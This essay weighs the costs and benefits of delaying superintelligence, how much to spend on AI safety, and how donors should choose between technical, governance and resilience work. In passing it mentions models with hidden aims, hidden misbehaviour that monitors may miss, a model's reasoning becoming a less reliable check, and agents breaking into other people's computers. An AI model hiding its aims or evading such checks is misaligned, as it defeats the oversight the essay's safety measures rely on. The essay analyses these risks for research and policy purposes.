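| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50%, progress of 1% a year removes only half a percentage point in the first year, which isn't worth the deaths that occur during the delay. Progress of 90% a year cuts the risk to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so there is soon little to gain from waiting longer. The longest waits are for rates in between, when each year reduces the risk but much of it remains.

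Bostrom then changes what the decision-maker values. Each row in the next table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits are Bostrom's, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
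| Only years of life count | 97% | 8 months | None | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | 44% | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one now. The 1,400 years are then equivalent to about 33, and the 40 years to about 18, so a 35-fold gain becomes less than twofold and the limit drops from 97% to 44%.

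A better quality of life after launch instead favors an earlier launch, because people who wait miss something good as well as risk death. This effect soon levels off, because once life after launch is attractive enough, the main concern is reaching it alive. Making that life a thousand times better then hardly changes the best launch date.

Diminishing value means that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would live 1,390. Bostrom takes his figure from health economics, and it corresponds to only mild caution. Someone with these preferences would accept a gamble with a bit more than a 60% chance of doubling the value of their remaining life and an almost 40% chance of immediate death. Many people would surely refuse that gamble, and for them, launching on the schedule in the last row would still be too early.

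### Why pause near the end?

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, and safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study it and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow again as they solved the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

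Bostrom sums up the best plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning building the system quickly and then pausing before launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year during the five years it takes to build the system, it is 39% when the system is ready. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to 20%. If developers could also choose how fast to build, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%.

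The length of this 1.3-year pause mostly reflects his assumptions, since it ends exactly when the fast progress does. Nobody knows how quickly the risk would fall. The calculation is a good argument for pausing while research on a finished system is going well, but it gives little reason to prefer 1.3 years to five. The case for hurrying beforehand is weaker still, because it requires the fast safety progress to arrive on schedule and a developer willing to stop when it has a finished system and rivals close behind.

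With tests, developers don't need to fix a launch date in advance. They can launch when the results are good and wait when they are bad. If developers start out unsure how dangerous the system is, testing in this five-year scenario lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

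He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work into military programmes or by never ending. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. With leads of a few months, that pause would be shorter than the 1.3 years his model favours, and a longer one would depend on whether governments can enforce it.

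### What if AI mainly makes people richer?

Bostrom's high limits depend on people living longer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk would be worth taking for economic growth. He imagines an AI that each year makes consumption grow by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good, and keeps the wealth gained by then.

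Running the AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by the growth rate, g, but also exposes each person to a probability δ of dying. The value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption is v. Society should keep running the AI as long as g is greater than δ × v, and stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 here. Jones starts v at about 6, based on what people give up to avoid small risks of death.

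As people grow richer, v rises because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and so how unwilling people are to risk what they have.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
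| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so it is worth running a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling of 7 on a scale where life today is worth 6, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14% (1 − 6/7). Economists commonly use values of γ between 1 and 3, and the acceptable risk falls sharply as γ rises within that range.

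The tolerable risk rises again if AI also reduces mortality, because that ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. As a rough illustration, suppose AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted the future by 1% a year. Their remaining life would be worth 67 of today's years instead of 50, which would justify a 25% risk even if they became no richer.

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. In the corrected version, pausing is best for some settings. These models are simple enough for anyone to rerun, but their precise results deserve little trust.

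### Do future generations count?

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this especially odd because Bostrom helped make the far future a serious moral concern. He accuses Bostrom of publishing calculations that favour speed while remaining free to say they aren't his recommendations.

In online replies to other critics, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. This is a reasonable defence of the research but a weaker one of the abstract, which says that high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting" and mentions the restriction to existing people only in passing.

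Many people alive today care whether humanity continues and whether their grandchildren will have children, and an analysis that leaves out future generations leaves out this concern too. Bostrom thinks concern for living relatives roughly cancels out, since the young also want their parents to be saved, but that doesn't cover concern for people who haven't been born. He replied to one critic that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. That is true, but people who care less about future generations can still care about preventing extinction, and even a modest concern changes the result a lot.

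If the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's basic model puts the best launch date about 9 years away, when the risk would be 32%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

Some risks from AI can be acceptable even when we count future people, because a war or an engineered plague might destroy humanity while it waits for safer AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also found that selfish decision-makers should be willing to take larger risks, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

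### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which a surgeon would seek from a patient before operating. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that the outcome will probably not come from the most legitimate process anyway, so the useful question is how people might nudge it. That may be a fair prediction, but it doesn't justify building superintelligence without permission.

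Consent matters more because people's interests conflict. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula someone who expects to live five more years should launch immediately, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait about 13 years. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date. This is a serious objection to comfortable people who want to wait indefinitely. But his argument depends on the poor receiving the treatments, which the owners of a superintelligence might not provide.

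One critic pointed out that, in the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Hardly anyone would approve a medical programme that killed 1.6 billion people to give the rest long lives. Bostrom replied that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That could explain why the certain deaths seem worse, since everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. But the gamble is worse in another way, because the medical programme would leave survivors who could carry on the human race.

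The model also has no outcome worse than death. If a small group used an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else, people might live for centuries under a tyranny they couldn't escape. Including that possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

### How likely is the medical benefit?

Bostrom's main results assume that a successful launch of superintelligence gives everybody youthful health at once. Suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance of this, and otherwise people live as long as they would have anyway. The highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 77% if all years count equally, and from 44% to about 7% with a 3% discount rate. Someone who discounts the future therefore needs to be fairly confident in the health benefits before accepting even a small chance of extinction, unless they expect superintelligence to improve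 life in other ways.

Longer lives might also come from ordinary medical research or from AI much weaker than superintelligence. Critics object that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely these alternatives are. He agrees that better longevity medicine would make a later launch preferable, but notes that progress has been slow. If a system is ready now and has a 50% risk, the best pause in his model is 1.3 years. If the death rate fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Funding research on ageing would therefore help people directly and also mean that fewer die during a pause.

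### Which inputs decide the answer?

Whether faster AI is worth the risk depends most on how much weight we give future people. If we give them a lot, the 62 million deaths a year can justify only a very small increase in the risk of extinction. If we give them none, the answer depends on how likely the medical benefit is, how much people discount the future, and how quickly waiting makes a launch safer. Technical safety research affects that last factor, and better research can make the best delay longer or shorter.

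Bostrom's model also overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but the current rate is about 0.76% because most people alive today are still far from old age.

Suppose the risk is 10%, the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, and falls by a tenth each year. Considering only people alive today, the best choice is to launch at once if we use Bostrom's death rate, but to wait about four years if we use the real one.

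## How much should be spent, and where does the next dollar help most?

Most of the work that could make a later AI launch safer costs money, and governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. If a road barrier costs $50 million and will probably prevent five deaths, it costs $10 million per life saved. American agencies approve safety measures up to roughly that price. They call it the value of a statistical life because nobody knows in advance whose life the barrier will save.

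Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. He also points out that during the coronavirus pandemic Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doesn't claim 4% was the right amount.

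### Jones's rule

Imagine someone who divides their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. Consumption gives them well-being u(c). The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises, and V is the value today of the life they would lose. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would do as consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the well-being lost with a dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that a dollar buys, times the value of life. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so η = −δ′(x) × x / δ(x). Substituting this and rearranging gives

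x / c = η × δ × V / (u′(c) × c)

Spending relative to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending × the risk × the value of life. The last term is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

In Jones's cautious case, the risk is 1%, and spending 1% more lowers it by 0.01% of its value. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of one year's consumption, since it measures the value of life in years of consumption. That is about $1,000 per American, or $340 billion in total. Jones later reached the same 1.8% by assuming a risk a tenth as large and spending ten times as effective.

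### What the full model recommends

The rule is only a first estimate, because both the risk and the effectiveness of spending change as people spend more. Jones's full model accounts for this. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk is half as large, the best level is 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, the original 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

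In the model, the best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, either because the risk is very small or because money does little to reduce it. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety in the baseline case, so the best amount would fall to zero if spending were a fifth as effective. Across his 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in about a third of them.

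The baseline result looks too high by Jones's own valuation. Ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000, but would reduce their risk of death by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model apparently includes the cost of only one year of spending, although people would pay for ten. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount at a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. The 15.8% and 8.3% figures then apply to risks of 10% and 5%. These are the medians from the two latest surveys of AI researchers, so anyone who accepts them still has reason to support very large spending.

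Even a corrected model wouldn't show which measures work. Jones assumed how effective spending would be, and his slides list the evidence for it as an open question. The spending could cover interpretability research, respirators or the output lost in a pause, and a government could spend 8% of GDP on measures that save no one. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right amount is, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

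### How much do people spend now?

Nobody publishes a complete total. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

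Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 donors and funds whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.9 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Some of this money appears twice because donors give to each other's funds, and some of the 2026 figures are targets. The totals also leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves.

| What the figure covers | Money | People |
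|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, including security and training | About 600 full-time in 2025 |
| Governance, including policy research and advocacy | No separate total | About 500 full-time in 2025 |
| Resilience: biosecurity only | Over $150 million from Coefficient Giving by September 2026, up from $65 million in all of 2025 | No reliable count |
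| All AI safety giving listed by Manifund | About $1.9 billion expected in 2026 | About 140 staff at the funders |

Headcounts depend heavily on who counts as a safety worker. The 600 work at organisations known for technical safety, so the figure misses many university researchers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) counts about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of their employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, whereas the 600 includes only 15 people there.

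Published research is also a poor measure. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort 378 publications by title and found safety's share falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but it missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research. Commenters also pointed out that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so publications overstate safety's share of their research.

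Spending on AI development is far larger than any of these sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is nearly 400 times the donors' total. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because data centres also serve ordinary customers and the donors' total excludes safety work inside companies. But even Jones's cautious $340 billion, spread over ten years, would be $34 billion a year, about 18 times what donors expect to give in 2026.

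Spending on resilience is the hardest to measure because most of it comes from ordinary budgets. Companies and governments worldwide spend more than $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, and hospitals would buy masks even if no one feared an AI-designed virus. Donors who worry about AI give much less to biosecurity than to work on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gave about 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

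### Why the next dollar matters more than the average one

Donors often compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good done by solving 1% of a problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done by the extra dollar.

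Suppose that solving 1% of problem A would save 10,000 lives, and solving 1% of problem B would save 5,000. In both fields, 1% more resources solves another 0.2% of the problem. People already spend $1 billion a year on A and $100 million on B, so an extra $1 million raises A's resources by 0.1% and B's by 1%. That $1 million would save 200 lives if spent on A (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1) and 1,000 if spent on B (5,000 × 0.2 × 1), so B is the better choice even though it is half as large a problem.

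Neglectedness can mislead donors, since a field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it. Whether a field counts as neglected also depends on how broadly a donor defines it. Cybersecurity as a whole is not neglected, but the volunteers who maintain widely used free software receive very little of the $200 billion.

A field's past success is a poor guide to what more money would achieve, because donors usually fund the best projects first. If $1 billion has lowered a risk by one percentage point, the average is 0.1 points per $100 million, but the next $100 million might achieve only 0.01. A newer field might have achieved 0.05 points with its first $100 million and still offer 0.03 for the next. The next $100 million would then achieve three times as much in the newer field, even though the older field has the better average. Returns can also rise with spending. Half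 an inspection system for AI chips may be worth very little, so the money that completes it may be worth a great deal.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective health programmes, applies this by funding every programme it finds above a minimum level of cost-effectiveness, set as a multiple of a fixed benchmark. It lowered that minimum from 8 times the benchmark to 6 because it expected more money, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). This may lead to about $90 million in extra grants this year. Most of its programmes are still well above the minimum, but one that only just qualifies now does about three quarters as much good per dollar as one that only just qualified before.

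Returns in AI safety could fall faster. In a scenario modelled by PierreChuzeville (2026) in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, the money available each year grows 31-fold between 2025 and 2028, while the amount the field can use well grows only about fourfold. The inputs are one forum writer's assumptions about private fortunes, so the exact figures are unreliable. There is better evidence that the field is short of people. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. An experienced research manager may therefore help more than another million dollars would, unless that money would persuade the manager to join. Money given now can also help organisations grow before they need to do more.

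A donor also has to consider what would happen without their donation. If Coefficient Giving would have funded a project anyway, a donor who pays for it first frees up Coefficient Giving's money for its next-best project. A small donor can often do more by finding good projects that the large funders have missed or can't support.

### Two invented grants

The chain of four factors gives a way to compare grants for different kinds of work. With the made-up probabilities used earlier, the total risk was 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4%. Suppose a donor can make one of two $10 million grants. The first pays for technical research that lowers the chance of harmful behaviour by 2% of its value, from 0.2 to 0.196. The second pays for equipment that lowers the chance that defences fail by 5% of its value, from 0.5 to 0.475. The total risk would then be

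- with the research grant, 0.8 × 0.196 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.92%
- with the defence grant, 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.475 × 0.5 = 3.80%

The defence grant lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points and the research grant by 0.08, so the defence grant is two and a half times as good. The ranking doesn't depend on the made-up probabilities, because cutting any factor by 5% of its value cuts the product by 5%.

But neither grant achieves anything unless people use the results. Developers might be 90% likely to adopt the new technique because it also makes their products more reliable, while hospitals and power companies might be only 25% likely to install the equipment. The expected reductions are then 0.072 points for research and 0.05 for defences, and the ranking reverses. The defence grant is better only if its chance of adoption is more than 40% of the research grant's, or 36% here. A donor choosing between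 them may learn more from asking hospitals what they would install than from refining the estimate of 5%.

The technique's value also depends on who adopts it. In the earlier example with two equally likely worlds, nearly all of the risk was in the careless one. If every developer in the careful world used the technique and nobody in the careless world did, it would have a 50% chance of adoption but would remove less than a hundredth of the risk it would remove if developers in both worlds used it.

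### Is it better than saving lives now?

Donors and governments could instead buy malaria nets or vaccines, which already save lives. People who give future generations full weight would answer that preventing extinction does far more good. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) think a democratic government shouldn't rely on this argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without depending on this concern for the far future.

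Their approach lets us compare the two kinds of spending by cost per life saved. The best health programmes save a life for very roughly $5,000. If AI would otherwise kill everyone, a safety programme's expected number of lives saved is the fall in risk times the 8.2 billion people now alive. The table shows the results for a $1 billion programme.

| Fall in extinction risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved worldwide | Cost per life | Cost per American life, counting Americans only |
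|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 million | $120 | $2,900 |
| 0.01 | 820,000 | $1,200 | $29,000 |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | $12,000 | $290,000 |
| 0.0001 | 8,200 | $120,000 | $2.9 million |
| 0.00001 | 820 | $1.2 million | $29 million |

The programme beats the health programmes if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 41,000. It would be four times as good as the health programmes if it lowered the risk by 0.01 points, and less than half as good if it lowered the risk by 0.001 points. Nobody can measure extinction risk precisely enough to tell those two effects apart.

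A government that counts only its own citizens can justify the programme with a much smaller effect than a donor would need. Valuing a life at $10 million, the United States should support the programme if it would save 100 Americans on average. That takes a fall in risk of only 0.00003 percentage points, about an eightieth of the fall a donor would need. Shulman and Thornley can therefore be right that governments spend far too little, even if someone with $5,000 to give would save more lives by buying malaria nets.

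Whether 0.0024 percentage points is a lot to expect from $1 billion depends on the total risk. If the total is 4%, the programme has to remove only about 1/1,600 of it, but if the total is 0.1%, it has to remove about 1/40. Sceptics and worried researchers will therefore often disagree about a grant even when they agree about how well the work would go.

The comparison so far slightly favours work on AI, because it counts all lives equally. Health programmes mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the required effect by about half, to roughly 0.0037 points. On the other hand, these figures leave out smaller catastrophes. A better defence against engineered viruses might prevent an attack that would have killed ten million people.

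### Are these figures only guesses?

The strongest criticism of such comparisons is that they set a measured effect beside an invented one. Researchers have counted deaths in villages with and without malaria nets, but nobody has observed the world both with and without an interpretability programme. Anyone can therefore make a favourite project look good by multiplying its assumed effect by ten. Of the two invented grants, the research grant would save nearly six million lives on average for $10 million, or less than $2 a life, if it had a 90% chance of adoption. The arithmetic is correct, but it is hard to believe that any real grant is that good.

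Donors make the problem worse when they choose the projects with the highest estimated cost-effectiveness. Suppose 100 projects would each save a life for $10,000, but estimates of their cost are often wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The projects that look best will seem to save a life for about $1,000, entirely because of errors in the estimates. Health programmes are less affected because trials keep these errors small. A donor should therefore distrust a very high estimate for work on AI more than a moderately high one for malaria nets.

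The calculations are still useful because a donor who can't estimate a programme's effect can ask what effect it would need, such as the 0.0024 points above, and whether that is believable. A donor who skips the calculation and gives everything to health programmes is still assuming that work on AI would have less than the needed effect.

Donors can also pay for better information before they commit the full amount. Suppose that a $1 billion programme is equally likely to lower extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points or to do nothing, and that a $50 million trial would show which. A donor who skips the trial, funds the programme and gives the $50 million to health programmes saves 420,000 lives on average. A donor who runs the trial first, then spends the $1 billion on the programme if it works and on health programmes if it doesn't, saves 510,000. A trial can show whether developers adopt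 a technique, monitors catch hidden misbehaviour, or staff wear the respirators, though it can't measure extinction risk directly. Trials also take time, so one is worth running only if the results will be ready before the danger arrives.

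## Should technical safety come first?

Donors can divide their money between technical safety work, governance and societal resilience, but a researcher or an official usually has to choose one. That choice depends partly on whether the fields are substitutes, meaning that success in one reduces the need for the other, or complements, meaning that success in one makes the other more valuable.

A developer could stop a model from helping a novice make a dangerous virus by keeping the relevant knowledge out of it, or a law could restrict the model to approved laboratories. If either measure worked perfectly, the other would add almost nothing, so they are substitutes.

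A test for hidden aims and a law against releasing models that fail it make each other more useful. Suppose better research raises the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 80% to 90%. If developers hold back 90% of the models it catches, the improvement stops the release of another 9% of dangerous models, but if they hold back 30%, it stops another 3%.

### The case for technical work

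No law can make developers use a method that nobody has invented. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) compared rules and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the methods then available. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for serious dangers, but no test existed for many of those dangers. An American executive order of 2023 required companies to report large training runs, but officials had no way to check whether a company was hiding one.

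Legislators can demand a result before anyone knows how to achieve it. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, which no car on sale could do. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975, although Congress had to postpone the full standards. Officials could check compliance by measuring exhaust gases, but nobody can yet measure whether a model has hidden aims. A simple pause in development, however, wouldn't need a working alignment method.

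A finished technique can also spread without a vote. Developers adopted training from human feedback because it improved their products, and a new government can't repeal it. By contrast, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. But techniques spread this way only when they are cheap or profitable, and they can stop working. For example, reading a model's reasoning became a less reliable check with GPT-6 Astra.

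Badly designed policy can do harm. Reuel and colleagues warn that compulsory registration or approval before sale could burden researchers and protect large companies without making AI safer. They recommend bringing more technical experts into government, which is an argument for better governance as much as for technical research.

Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues for funding alignment research when politics is blocked. Fox compares AI to social media, where companies knew how strongly their algorithms could shape what people read years before the public became concerned. Researchers can use those years even if legislators don't. The argument is weaker now than it was in early 2025 because Congress is considering several AI safety bills, though none has passed.

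### The case for governance and resilience

Developers already pay for some safety work, because unreliable products lose customers and accidents bring lawsuits. A company that cares only about profit will keep paying until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on capability. Suppose it would spend $100 million on research to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers. If a donor pays for $20 million of the same research and publishes it, the company can cut its own budget to $80 million. The total amount of safety work stays the same, and the company can spend the $20 million it saved on making its models more capable.

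This argument applies only to work that the company would have done anyway. A developer would bear only a small part of the losses from a global catastrophe, so it has little financial reason to study failures that are rare or far in the future. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, therefore advise governments and charities to favour research that does much more to reduce large dangers than to improve products. One example is deliberately building models that show a dangerous failure, so that researchers can study it. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with the examples, so a donor would need advice from several specialists.

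Research that prevents small accidents might create a similar problem. Visible failures make companies and voters more cautious, as the Hugging Face attack did, so preventing minor failures might also remove the pressure for laws that would prevent major ones. But leaving known faults in place in the hope of a useful scare would be reckless, because nobody can choose how large the accident will be. Public tests and compulsory incident reports can warn people instead.

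Safety researchers also need chips that a company could use to serve customers or build stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. At full speed, it needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator makes it move computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose about two months' service. In the model, this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%.

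These results come from assumed inputs, so they aren't forecasts. They show how a rule and technical research can complement each other, since the regulator secures the computing power and the researchers use it to improve safety. Taking the computing power from capability research instead would slow the developer and give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers would wait longer for better models. In Gan's model, this becomes the cheaper choice once capability research uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power. According to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

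Some safety research speeds up AI progress. Guest and colleagues point out that human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, which probably gave OpenAI more money for later models. They also cite a team that said its method for helping models handle longer texts "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability research. The forum essay *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, addressed to effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), argues that much alignment research is also capability research. It recommends campaigning for a pause instead.

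Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental discoveries matter much, because so many people already work on capability directly. The effect on sales is a stronger concern, because safer products are often better. They still consider alignment research extremely valuable and suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. That would slow the spread of dangerous ideas but also make errors harder to find.

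The essay adds that outsiders can do little because only the leading developers have the best models. This is less true now that open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier and some outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

Defences work no matter which developer fails to make its AI safe. But hospitals and power companies can neglect defences, just as developers can neglect safety techniques.

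### Could safety research help the reckless?

The forum essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that research can raise the chance of catastrophe when developers are free to ignore it. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because it attracts investment and helps with their research.
2. Careful developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
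3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and regulation, careful developers adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless ones do.

If all this is true, each new safety measure slows careful developers and lets reckless ones get ahead. Their lead then grows, because better models bring in more money and speed up research.

Suppose a careful developer is certain to finish first and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while its reckless rival would have a 30% chance. A new technique halves the careful developer's risk to 5% but slows its work. The risk is then 5% if it still finishes first and 30% if the rival overtakes it. The technique makes people safer only if the careful developer has more than an 80% chance of staying ahead. If the rival adopts enough of the technique to lower its own risk to 20%, that threshold falls to about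 67%.

The essay's author thinks the weakest premise may be that careful developers are slower. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run supports it, but OpenAI's pauses after its security failures show that carelessness can slow a developer too. The claim that a lead grows by itself is also doubtful, since followers learn by copying and have stayed within months of the frontier. The claim that developers adopt safety measures unevenly has better support, because companies differed widely in how well they kept their 2023 promises to the White House.

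Even if every premise is true, it doesn't follow that researchers should stop. The essay's best scenario combines strong research with strong regulation, and its author would rather spend more on advocacy than cut research budgets.

Helping careful developers can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, subsidising a competitor that is much more careful than the others often makes people safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. This is plausibly because the subsidy makes the race closer, and a small difference in caution doesn't make up for the added risk.

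A careful developer that falls behind may also stop being careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The 338 participants in the main analysis were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose unsafe play more often than those who were ahead.

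Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns through exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they registered in advance. For example, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often people played unsafe. In addition, an unsafe choice in the game endangered only the player who made it, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everyone.

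### Would safer systems tempt developers to take bigger risks?

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. The economist Philip Trammell shows in *Notes on risk compensation* how this could cancel or outweigh the benefit of safety research, even with a single developer and no race.

In Trammell's model, S is the amount of safety work that researchers have done, and the developer then chooses how capable an AI to deploy, C. The chance that there is no catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at 0, life without AI at k, and life with AI at C + k. On average, it can expect

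e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

This is highest when C = S − k, as long as S is greater than k. The chance of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)). In the table, k is 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 86% |

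If the developer kept capability at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. Instead, the developer triples capability and the chance falls to 47%. This choice makes sense for the developer, whose expected value rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

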